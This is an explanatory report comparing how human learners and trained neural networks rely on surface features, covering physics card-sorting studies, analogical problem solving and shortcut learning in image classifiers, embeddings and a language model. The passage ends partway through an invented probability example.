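# Reliance on surface features in human learners and in trained neural networks

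## What surface features and shortcuts are, and why people and networks are compared

A learner relies on surface features when it gets answers right by using something that merely accompanies the answer, such as an object mentioned in a problem or the hospital an X-ray came from. Educational psychologists have studied this in students for more than forty years. Machine-learning researchers study shortcut learning, a fault in neural networks that looks very similar. Whether these are one phenomenon or two that resemble each other is an open question.

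Suppose a student reads a worked example about two cars and learns to calculate when the faster one overtakes the slower. The student can easily solve another problem about two cars with new speeds by copying the procedure, but usually fails to solve a problem that needs the same equation but tells a different story. This is the typical result in the studies that Chi and VanLehn (2012) reviewed in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*.

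In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images only by hospital system gives an AUC of 0.861. The hospital system can be identified from the image alone, since a separate network that the researchers trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time.

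### Surface features, deep structure and transfer

A surface feature is something literally present in a problem or stimulus, such as a car, a keyword or a colour. Researchers mostly agree on this definition, as Chi and VanLehn note, but they agree much less about deep structure. In work on problem solving, deep structure usually means the rule or equation that yields the solution, but other researchers use it for a general schema, the causal plot of a story, or a student's mental model of blood circulation. It can also mean a relation between things. For example, a plank across a stream and a dental bridge have almost no features in common, but each connects two things. In this report, deep structure means the principle or relation that determines how a problem is solved, whatever objects the problem mentions. Transfer is using what one learned on one problem to solve another that looks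 different. The best-known evidence that beginners attend to surface features instead of deep structure comes from sorting tasks, in which Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found that experts start from physics principles and novices from a problem's literal features.

Chi and VanLehn propose that experts find deep structure by working out how the literal features of a problem interact, then noticing relations among those interactions. These would often be everyday relations like "equal to" or "greater than". Chi and VanLehn call this idea speculative. If they are right, experts and novices start from the same words on the page but compute different things from them. A network likewise has only the pixels to work from, whichever rule it learns.

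### How a network learns, and the stars and moons

The standard small example of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), as does much of the topic's current vocabulary. The task in the example is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and outputs a number that stands for "star" or "moon". The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Each training picture is labelled with the correct answer. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and a procedure called the optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over many pictures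 until the answers mostly agree with the labels. Training measures only this agreement, and nobody tells the network what a star is or that shape matters.

In the training pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller than stars. At least three rules therefore fit every training picture: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. Shape was the intended rule, meaning the one the designer wanted the learner to acquire.

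Researchers usually test a network by splitting the available pictures at random, training it on one part and testing it on the other. This is a same-distribution test (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), in which the items are new but drawn in the same way as the training examples. The simple three-layer network in the example did very well on this test, but the result could not show whether it relied on position, because stars in the test pictures also sat top right or bottom left. A shifted test (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.) uses items that differ systematically from the training examples. When the objects appeared in other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

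A shifted test can only expose the rules that its shift breaks. If the network had passed after the objects moved, it could still have been using either size or shape, and telling which would have required pictures with randomised sizes.

The network learned position rather than shape because of its inductive bias. Every learner has such a bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. Architecture matters a great deal in this example because the network was fully connected, so every pixel position had its own weights. According to a footnote in the paper, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The same pictures would then have led to a different rule.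 The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a popular version of the paper by three of its authors, says that there is no reason to expect the network to settle on either position or shape, since both are valid solutions under the training set-up. The pictures alone give no reason to expect one over the other, but the claim is too strong because the network's inductive bias does.

Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards learning a simple rule first, even when that rule does not fit all the data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give an example in which a network has to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the digits are coloured red or green in a way that mostly reveals the answer. The network learned to use colour early in training and came to rely mainly on the digits themselves only later. A related effect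 in psychology is cue competition, in which learning about one predictive cue reduces learning about another that is present with it. For example, an animal that already expects food after a flash of light may fail to learn a second signal that appears with the light and predicts the food just as well.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues describe four sets of rules a learner could end up with, each inside the one before, to show where shortcuts fit. The stored list in the second row is an illustration added for this report.

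| Set of rules | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Shifted pictures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | may fail | may fail | may fail | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Rules that solve the training pictures | pass | may fail | may fail | A stored list of every training picture and its label |
| Rules that also pass a same-distribution test | pass | pass | may fail | Position, or number of white pixels |
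| The intended rule | pass | pass | pass | Shape |

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change in ways that the intended rule would handle. An ordinary benchmark score can reveal that a network has only memorized its training examples, but not whether its rule relies on position or shape.

The last row depends on somebody's purpose, because which rule is intended is, in the paper's words, "in the eye of the beholder". If a machine were meant to sort pictures by the object's position, position would be the intended rule and shape would be incidental.

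There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues find three in use: a feature that works on same-distribution data but fails under a shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature so brittle that tiny deliberate changes to the input overturn it. Different definitions can classify the same example differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must provide information about the label in training *that the core part does not already provide*, but no such information once the system is in use. Hospital identity in the pneumonia case plausibly qualifies, since the lungs in an X-ray do not settle the diagnosis and the hospital adds information. Position in the stars-and-moons pictures, the field's standard example of a shortcut, does not qualify because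 shape already fixes the label. The definition by failure under a shift covers both cases, which is a good reason to use it here.

Real networks also tend to mix rules. The pneumonia network used more than the type of metal marker on the X-ray, although *The Gradient* describes it as having looked only at that. All the Indiana images came from one hospital system, so knowing the system could not help to rank them, yet the network still scored 0.815. It had learned something else, perhaps about lungs and perhaps about other cues within a hospital, such as which department took the image. The strongest evidence of this mix is that the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, and reached 0.931 only when the two were pooled and it could gain from telling them apart.

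Zech and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on those systems. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one, the network's score rose on the two systems but not in Indiana. This is better evidence than the original gap because hospitals differ in many ways, and the experiment changed only one of them.

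Newer systems still have this problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease sign to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing models on the results. In all four, adding one sign changed the predictions for other diseases. Even in the least affected model, an added lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked for something else, and a model should then detect an enlarged heart.

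### Surface, simple, salient, shortcut

Four properties are easy to confuse. A feature is on the surface if it is literally present. A rule is simple if it is short to state. A feature is salient if the learner notices it easily. A rule is a shortcut if it fails after a shift but the intended rule still works. A rule can use a surface feature without being a shortcut. For example, the outline of a moon is as much on the surface of a picture as the moon's position, and the intended rule uses the outline.

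In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used pictures that each contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape gave an imperfect clue to the correct label, and the researchers varied how reliable each clue was and how large each shape was. When both clues were right 90% of the time and the circle was larger, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied on the circle's colour more than a statistically ideal classifier would. It still did so when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue.

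Both colours are surface features here, and "go by the circle" and "go by the square" are equally short rules. The circle is more salient, at least to this network, because it fills more pixels. Whether the circle rule is a shortcut depends on later pictures, so no one can tell from the training pictures alone. The rule fails if the circles later take random colours. If the squares do instead, the circle rule still works and the square rule fails.

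Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's "availability", or how easily a network can use it, from its "predictivity", or how often it points to the right label. In a version of the task with plain numbers instead of pictures, linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, and deeper networks showed more of it. So salience depends on how the learner is built as well as on the stimulus.

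Simplicity is also hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several measures proposed for networks, including whether a feature varies slowly across inputs, whether a linear readout can recover it before any training, and how short a program could compute it. These measures need not match what a person would call simple. For example, the network learned the position rule for stars and moons ("top right or bottom left"), even though a person can state the shape rule in fewer words ("has points"). Networks also pick up fine-grained image patterns that people can barely see, so a feature can be salient to one learner and practically absent for another.

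### The claim that all learners do this

*The Gradient* describes a similar case in an Oxford laboratory, where rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle differences in wall colour. This was odd because rats have crude colour vision at best. The researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint, and when they controlled for odour, the ability disappeared.

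Geirhos and colleagues compared this story with neural networks and suggested in their preprint's abstract that shortcut learning "may be a common characteristic of learning systems, biological and artificial alike". The abstract of the journal version, *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, keeps the "may be". The preprint's conclusion makes the stronger claim that shortcut learning "appears to be a ubiquitous characteristic" of such systems.

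The biological evidence for this is limited. The account of the rats comes from a conversation that one of the paper's authors had with the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The paper doesn't report how many rats were tested or how they scored.

The paper's human example uses two invented students, Alice and Bob. Alice loves history and has spent weeks absorbed in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob learned the chapter by rote the night before the exam. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, with three numbers to choose from, and Bob does better. The paper calls Bob's method surface learning. Educational researchers also speak of a surface approach to learning, which means studying to reproduce material for a test rather than to understand it. The paper cites a study of how multiple-choice exams and essays affect this approach.

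Bob is also a doubtful match for the network. The rats used a cue that happened to correlate with colour, much as position correlated with shape. Bob, by contrast, memorised the chapter that the exam asked about. In terms of the four sets, he is closer to the stored list than to the position rule.

The paper makes a modest claim for the two examples, calling them "an interesting frame of reference". It also mentions cue competition in animals, which has been studied in proper experiments, and it warns against assuming that a machine that performs like a person uses a person's strategy. The same caution applies to failures, because a student and a network can both fail on an unfamiliar problem for unrelated reasons. Two anecdotes could not settle whether every learner with limited examples must take shortcuts, which is partly a theoretical question.

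To test the claim properly, people and networks need the same task, since failures on an exam about Hannibal can't be compared on a common scale with failures on a set of X-rays. They also need the same examples. The 2020 paper notes that people typically classify the stars and moons by shape, but people have years of experience with both shapes, while the network started from random weights. Finally, both need to take the same shifted test, because scores on familiar items don't show which rule either of them learned. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) meets the first two conditions unusually strictly. In that study, 207 people learned to classify pictures of bugs, and the researchers trained a separate network for each person on the exact sequence of trials that the person had seen.

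## How novices, experts and language models sort physics problems

The claim that novices sort physics problems by surface features and experts sort them by underlying structure comes mainly from a card-sorting experiment that Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) report in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* that other researchers had cited it more than 3,000 times by 2012, including in work on wine tasting and the philosophy of *Star Wars*. However, the original experiment used a small sample, and attempts to repeat its result have often failed.

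### The four studies of 1981

For Study One, Chi and colleagues took 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters, and typed each one on a card. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone grouped the problems by how similar their solutions would be. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't solve the problems first. They then sorted the cards a second time and explained their piles.

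The two groups looked similar on crude measures but differed in which cards they put together and what they called the piles. Experts made 8.4 piles on average and novices 8.6, and both groups nearly reproduced their first sort on the second try. Experts took longer on the first sort, at 18 minutes (45 seconds per problem) against 12 (30 seconds), and were slightly quicker on the second, at 4.6 minutes against 5.5. The table gives the four labels that covered the most cards in each group, out of 192 (24 cards for each of eight people).

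| Experts' label | People using it | Cards | Novices' label | People using it | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 6 | 36 | Angular motion | 7 | 39 |
| Energy principles | 6 | 33 | Springs | 6 | 17 |
| Momentum principles | 6 | 30 | Inclined planes | 4 | 15 |
| Angular motion | 6 | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 2 | 11 |

Novices and experts had only five of the 20 distinct labels in common. In one example, seven of the eight novices grouped a problem about a block on a slope with another problem about a block on a slope. Six of the eight experts grouped it with a problem about a spring, because energy conservation solves both.

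The novices' labels are less superficial than the usual summary suggests. Their largest pile, angular motion, was also one of the experts' four largest. Chi and colleagues counted literal physics terms in a problem, such as friction, as surface features. By that definition, a student who made a "friction" pile was sorting by surface features, even though friction often determines whether mechanical energy is conserved and therefore which method works.

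In ordinary textbook problems, certain objects tend to come with certain laws, so it is hard to tell which of the two someone is sorting by. Study Two used 20 problems that roughly crossed objects with laws, so that hanging blocks, for example, appeared in both force and energy problems. Two of the problems were identical except for the question. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block. In one version, the solver has to find the tension in the rope, which requires Newton's second law. In the other, the solver has to find the man's speed when he lands, which the researchers classed as an energy problem. A person should put these two problems in the same pile if they sort by objects, but in different piles if they sort by laws.

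Chi and colleagues reported results for four individuals and gave no group totals. H.P., a novice who had taken one mechanics course, made piles called "rotation", "spring", "inclined plane" and "always a block of some mass hanging down". The last pile contained two force problems and two energy problems. He also made a pile called "conservation of energy", but both problems in it were ones the researchers had designed to mislead, with stories about energy and solutions that depend mainly on momentum.

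G.V., a graduate student, made only three piles, one each for energy, momentum and balanced forces. Four of his placements disagreed with the researchers' own analysis. They suspected that features of the problem statements had led him to the wrong law, so surface features may mislead experts too. M.H., a fourth-year physics major, sorted in a way that fell between novice and expert, with piles such as "force problems that involve springs". V.V., a professor, matched the researchers' analysis best, differing on one problem, but he had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the same 20 problems for Study Four.

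The scoring assumes that each problem has one deep structure, but some have more than one. A student can find the landing speed of the man on the rope from energy conservation, or can use Newton's second law to get the man's acceleration, g(M₁ − M₂)/(M₁ + M₂), and then calculate the speed from the height. An assistant on the project solved some of the problems both ways and filed each under the law that seemed to him to give the simplest or most elegant solution, so a sorter who preferred the other law would be marked wrong.

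### What the experts knew that the novices did not

Studies Three and Four each used only two experts and two novices, but they provide more detail about the thinking behind the sorting. In Study Three, participants had three minutes to say everything they could about a category such as "inclined plane". H.P., a novice, listed the angle of the slope, the mass and height of the block, and the friction, and mentioned energy conservation only at the end. One of the experts began with Newton's laws and energy conservation and said when each applies. She then listed much the same physical details as H.P., so she still noticed surface features.

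Chi and colleagues also rewrote these transcripts as if-then rules. The experts' rules contained methods, such as "use F = MA". Several of H.P.'s rules gave a condition, such as the block being at rest, but no action. He seemed to know which details were relevant but not what to do with them.

In Study Four, two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students who had completed the course read the 20 crossed problems. They had to name a "basic approach" to each and say which features had led them to it. The physicists named laws and agreed almost every time. One of them first guessed the law after reading, on average, about a fifth of the problem. The students couldn't name an approach at this level. They either described problem solving in very general terms or went straight to the equations.

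When asked what cues they used, the students cited friction, gravity, pulleys, slopes and springs. The physicists cited conditions that a reader usually has to infer, such as "before and after situations" or the absence of external forces. Chi and colleagues call these second-order features. In one problem, for example, a girl on a stationary merry-go-round throws a rock. V.V. apparently saw this as a before and after situation with no external forces, and so as a problem about conservation of momentum.

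The drawback of relying on the objects in a problem is clearest when a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring with constant k, and the solver has to find the greatest compression. One physicist, J.L., considered energy conservation as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. She then checked for a definite end point and for energy losses, and equated the energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring. A student associated the falling block with F = Mg and the spring with F = −kx, noticed that both contain F, and set them equal.

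The student's method gives a compression of Mg/k, which is where the block would finally come to rest. This can't be the greatest compression, because it doesn't depend on how far the block falls. If X is the block's initial height above the spring and y is the greatest compression, energy conservation gives Mg(X + y) = ½ky². The greatest compression is therefore at least 2Mg/k, twice the student's answer, however short the fall.

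A side study suggests that novices notice the words that experts rely on. Eight novices and eight graduate students read the same 20 problems and circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices had also circled almost all of them. The evidence is indirect because the task was to judge difficulty, not to decide which law to use, but it fits Chi and VanLehn's proposal that experts work out more from the same words.

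### Attempts to repeat the result

Only seven of the 24 original problems are still known, from textbook numbers given in the 1981 paper. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, included these seven in a set of 25 that an algebra-based class of 109 students sorted. Another algebra-based class of 114 and a calculus-based class of 180 sorted a different set without the old problems. The table shows the percentage of people who used each label at least once. A dash means the 1981 paper lists no such label for that group.

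| Label | Novices, 1981 (8) | Experts, 1981 (8) | Algebra class, seven old problems (109) | Calculus class, new problems (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | – | 75 | 18 | 38 |
| Energy principles | – | 75 | 31 | 73 |
| Inclined planes | 50 | – | 19 | 18 |
| Pulleys | 37.5 | – | 16 | 2 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| Friction | 25 | – | 51 | 27 |

Many beginners used the experts' labels. Fewer sorted by slopes and pulleys than in 1981, but more sorted by friction, at least in the algebra class. Mason and Singh conclude that it is wrong to call all introductory students novices. They also find it hard to explain why none of the 1981 novices used expert labels, even given how small that group was.

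The absence of an energy label among the 1981 novices is weaker evidence than it looks. Chi and colleagues listed only labels that more than one person in a group had used, so one of the eight novices could have had an energy pile without it being listed. If novices used an energy label at the algebra class's rate of 31%, there would be about a 24% chance that no more than one in a random group of eight would use it. The calculus class's result is harder to reconcile with the 1981 result, because the 1981 novices also came from calculus-based courses and at that class's rate of 73% the chance would be below one in a thousand. But that class sorted different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

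The later students also worked on paper instead of with cards, were taking the course at the time, and were told not to sort by difficulty. Wolf and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the 1981 paper itself changed how physics is taught. If so, today's beginners may use labels like "energy conservation" partly because their courses stress them, and using the label doesn't show that a student could apply the law.

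The groups also overlapped when the researchers rated the quality of each pile. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2016) found that many students in the calculus-based course did as well as physics graduate students. This complicates the 1981 comparison, which used graduate students as the experts. Singh had earlier found that professors sorted better than graduate students, and so treated only professors as experts. Even professors don't always agree on the right categories. When Lin and Singh repeated the exercise with quantum mechanics problems, faculty members who scored the piles sometimes preferred another person's categories to their own.

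The results of a sorting study depend at least as much on which problems are used as on who sorts them. Wolf and colleagues describe a study in which Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students and 20 professors with four sets of problems. The first imitated the 1981 set and the second was a similar collection of textbook problems, and the results from both were inconclusive. Veldhuis built the other two sets from a fixed grid, such as four laws by four surface features, so that each problem had exactly one of each. The professors clearly sorted by law only with these two sets, and even then the students' behaviour was more complex than sorting by surface features.

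Wolf and colleagues then ran their own test, with 18 professors, 23 novices and 50 problems. Expertise explained only a small part of the differences between sorts. Most came from a separate trait they call "stacker" versus "spreader", roughly whether someone makes a few large piles or many small ones. They think this may explain why so many attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail. They also say such failures mostly go unpublished, though their evidence is an informal survey of colleagues.

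Wolf and colleagues also object to comparing sorts by their labels and pile sizes. Suppose two people each have a "conservation of energy" pile of five problems, one with problems 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and the other with 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. A count of labels and pile sizes treats these piles as identical, though they share only two problems. Wolf and colleagues therefore ignore the names. They set T_ik to 1 if problem i is in pile k and to 0 if it isn't, and for each pair of different problems they calculate X_ij = Σ_k T_ik T_jk, the number of piles that contain both. Two sorts are alike if they link the same pairs. The criticism applies to the 1981 tables of labels, but not to the result about the block on the slope, which came from an analysis of which cards people put together.

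Under the right conditions, novices and experts do sort physics problems differently, but the difference is one of degree. It is clearest when the experimenter has chosen the problems so that those with the same objects don't always involve the same physical laws.

### GPT-5 Thinking and 60 exam questions

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave the task to OpenAI's recently released language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text), GPT-5 Thinking. Because the original cards are lost, he used 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams he had set in 2008 and 2009. He uploaded them in one batch and asked the model to sort them by similarity of solution. He calls this the original prompt, but according to Mason and Singh, the exact wording of the 1981 instructions is lost, so his prompt can only approximate it.

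The model returned 18 categories, including "Forces & Newton's laws", "Fluids & buoyancy", circuits, optics, and one for an item that contained no physics. Kortemeyer judged the result "not novice-like" because it had no categories such as "car problems" or "read-a-graph problems".

However, most of these categories are topics, much like textbook chapters. The exams covered two semesters, from mechanics to nuclear physics, and across that range a sorter can largely infer a problem's topic from the objects in it. A question about a lens goes under optics whether the sorter attends to the lens or to the law of refraction. A program that only matched keywords could plausibly produce much of the same list.

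The mechanics questions are somewhat more informative. The model's energy category included rotational energy, and it had a separate category for rotation and torque. It may therefore have divided problems about rotating objects by method, which keyword matching would be less likely to do. But Kortemeyer did not cross objects with laws as Study Two did, so the test can't show whether the model sorted by method. He also had the model sort the questions only once, and no students sorted the same questions for comparison. One such result from a 2025 model provides very little evidence about language models in general.

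The model's attempts to solve problems are better evidence. It got 27 of 30 questions right on one exam and 25 of 30 on the other, and Kortemeyer thinks the questions are unlikely to have been in its training data in that form. It also solved a problem with two traps for people who plug numbers into formulas. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in a lift that a cable pulls upward with a known force. The solver has to find the scale reading on Earth, on the Moon with the same cable force, and on Earth with a 12-kilogram toddler in her place.

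GPT-5 Thinking first solved the problem in symbols and got a reading of mT/M, where m is the person's mass and M is the total mass. Gravity cancels, so the reading on the Moon is still 645 newtons. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons because the total mass changes too; simply dividing by five would give 129. A rule based on surface features would probably have failed one of these cases. But Kortemeyer published a paper about the same problem in 2016, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it.

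### Text embeddings and the Carnot engine

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for a piece of text. Texts used in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers use the distances between embeddings to group large numbers of student answers. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) checked whether the groups reflect the physics. They used a small set of statements that varied wording and content independently, much as Study Two had varied objects and laws.

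A Carnot engine is an ideal engine that turns the fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of the heat it takes from a hot source into work, where T_C and T_H are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements of this rule, each in different words, then made three flawed copies of each with almost the same words. One copy used degrees Celsius, one turned the ratio upside down, and one gave the fraction as T_C/T_H.

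These small changes greatly alter the answer. With the hot side at 500 kelvin and the cold side at 300, the correct fraction is 40%. The Celsius version gives about 88%, the inverted ratio gives a negative number, and the third version gives 60%.

Each correct statement's embedding was closest to those of its own three flawed copies. If the embeddings had captured the physics, the five correct statements would have been close together, or the statements with the same error would have been. The groups were more distinct after the researchers subtracted the average of all the embeddings, which removes what the statements have in common. Without that step, the groups matched the physics no better.

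This small demonstration used one embedding model and 20 statements, and the researchers judged the grouping by looking at plots. The test was also hard, because a statement and its flawed copy differ by only a few characters and share most of their meaning. The researchers did not ask people to sort the statements, so Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's comparison with novices is only an analogy.

They offer the demonstration as a possible explanation for a larger result. They had a language model transcribe 992 handwritten solutions from a thermodynamics exam in five ways, then computed embeddings by nine methods. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have slightly closer marks, but the best rank correlation was only 0.198 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Two students can get the same mark with different methods, so even a measure that captured the method perfectly might match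 the marks poorly, and the weak correlation doesn't by itself show reliance on wording.

The two machine results are compatible because GPT-5 Thinking was told to sort by solution, while an embedding gives one fixed set of distances whatever the user wants to compare. The exam study also suggests that these distances may not reflect a network's ability to solve problems. Two of the nine methods averaged the internal activity of language models built for mathematical reasoning, and these two also matched the marks only weakly.

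### What a sort shows about how a learner represents problems

Most problems resemble each other in several ways at once, and a sort shows which resemblance a person chose to use. The expert who talked about inclined planes knew the surface details as well as the laws, so she could have sorted the problems as a novice does if asked. But a novice who sorts by springs and slopes may not be able to sort by laws, and it takes a further test to find out. Study Four was such a test, and its two students could not name the laws when asked for an approach.

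Crossed problems can show which kind of similarity a sorter used, much as moving the stars showed that the network relied on position. Study Two and the Carnot statements, although small, are therefore more informative than Study One and the GPT-5 test.

Sorting also provides little evidence about the order in which people think, because the finished piles would look the same whatever the order. Experts may first form a full picture of a problem and then classify it, which would explain why they took longer in Study One. Alternatively, they may classify it from a few words and use the category to guide the rest of their reading. Chi and colleagues preferred the second account, partly because of J.L.'s early guesses and partly because of an earlier finding that college students can sometimes tell the type of an algebra problem from its first phrase, such as "a river steamer".

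Memory tests avoid some of these difficulties because they don't rely on anyone's labels or ask people what they consider similar. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) reviews several. Chess masters who see a position for five seconds remember it far better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, so it comes from knowing chess patterns rather than from having a better memory. Skilled electronics technicians redraw a circuit from memory in functional groups, such as amplifiers and filters, while beginners group parts more by where they sit on the page. These results support the idea that experts organise what they see by how it works.

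A sorting task doesn't measure whether someone can solve the problems or apply a solution to a new one. Course grades, in turn, may not show how a student sees a problem. Both students in Study Four had earned an A in mechanics.

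## How people reuse a worked example

Ross and Kennedy, in *Generalizing From the Use of Earlier Examples in Problem Solving*, note that novices often think back to an earlier example while working on a new problem. To reuse the example, they have to think of it (retrieval), match its parts to those of the new problem (mapping), and change its solution to fit (adaptation). A sorting task can't separate these steps, because it shows people all the problems at once and doesn't ask them to solve any.

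Surface features matter most at retrieval, where they influence which example comes to mind. They also affect mapping, where similar objects can lead someone to put the wrong number into a formula.

### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on these steps use a medical puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a malignant stomach tumour, and surgeons can't operate. High-intensity rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour gets the full dose.

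Few people think of this solution unaided. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants found it, and he had prompted both. More people found it when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays", presumably because particles are easier to imagine dividing.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave students a story with a similar structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it like spokes on a wheel, but the ruler has mined them so that only small groups can pass safely. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

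The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue. The puzzle also includes nothing like the roads, so the solver has to infer that rays can come from many sides. The solver then has to adapt the solution, perhaps by using several ray machines, because a ray can't split up as an army can.

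The table shows how many people found the solution in three of the five experiments, counting partial versions.

| What people had | Number of people | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, with advice to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story and two irrelevant ones, memorised, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories, memorised, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
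| Only the relevant story, memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The hint was only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Anyone who needed only this hint to solve the problem must have remembered the story and been able to map and adapt it, but hadn't realized it was relevant. Poor memory can't explain the gap between 20% and 92%, because both groups had recalled about the same number of the story's 43 parts (an average of 32 with the hint and 34 without).

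Perfetto, Bransford and Franks rejected another possible explanation, that people thought of the story and dismissed it, after testing it with other problems in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context* (1983). Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus also reject it, based on a similar pattern in the radiation problem, where about 30% succeeded with the story alone and about 75% with a hint. They describe people as having stored the story but failed to access it.

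The unaided story may have helped even fewer than 20% of participants. That figure represents three people, two of whom gave partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories.

"Retrieval" has to include noticing that a remembered story is relevant. In another version, 20 people started on the puzzle, memorised the story, and then went back to the puzzle. Although they had just memorised the story, only 35% then found the solution without a hint. Gick and Holyoak suspect that preparing for a recall test made people store the story's details instead of its general principle.

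The hint also made the search unusually easy, because people had only three stories to try instead of everything they know. Even after the hint, about a quarter of the people in the last experiment never found the solution, so retrieval wasn't the only obstacle. The abstract puzzles that researchers give to both people and language models usually show both halves of an analogy, so they test mapping but not retrieval.

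### When the example is already in view

Another version of the story kept the fortress, the roads and the wording of the general's solution, but changed his aim to staging a parade that people in every region could see at once. Students who had this story in front of them, with advice to use it, found the medical solution 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the attack story. Since they didn't have to retrieve the story from memory, the difference probably comes from the weaker match between the two problems. Many students could still use the idea of splitting up without a complete match, since 49% is far above 8%.

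People can also copy a solution without adapting it. In a third story, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. The puzzle rules out surgery, but eight of the ten students who read this story suggested operating to clear a path for the rays or inserting a tube through the stomach wall, compared with 43% of the other students.

In another story, the general used a road that the ruler had left open. One student mapped this story correctly and worked out that she needed a single safe route to the tumour. She couldn't think of one, because she thought some tissue would always be in the way. Gick and Holyoak had the oesophagus in mind, and without that concrete detail she couldn't adapt the story.

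### Similar stories and similar objects

Gick and Holyoak did not vary how much the story looked like the medical puzzle, so these experiments don't show whether a closer resemblance would have brought the story to mind more easily. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices often use examples from the same field as the problem, such as statistics or programming, but much less often use a different-looking example from another field. Surface features could explain this, but problems from different fields also differ in other ways.

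Brian Ross tested surface features more directly in a 1984 experiment, which Gentner and colleagues describe. He taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. The story lines had no bearing on the mathematics. People did better when a test problem reused the story line taught with the principle it required, and worse when it reused one taught with a different principle.

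Ross later varied story lines and objects separately. Similar story lines mainly affected whether people thought of the earlier problem, which he judged by whether they wrote down its formula. Similar objects mainly affected how they filled in the formula.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose five mechanics take turns choosing at random from eight cars. The chance that the first three mechanics get the three newest cars, in order of age, is 1/(8 × 7 × 6), or 1 in 336. The formula is 1/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)), where n is the number of things to choose from.

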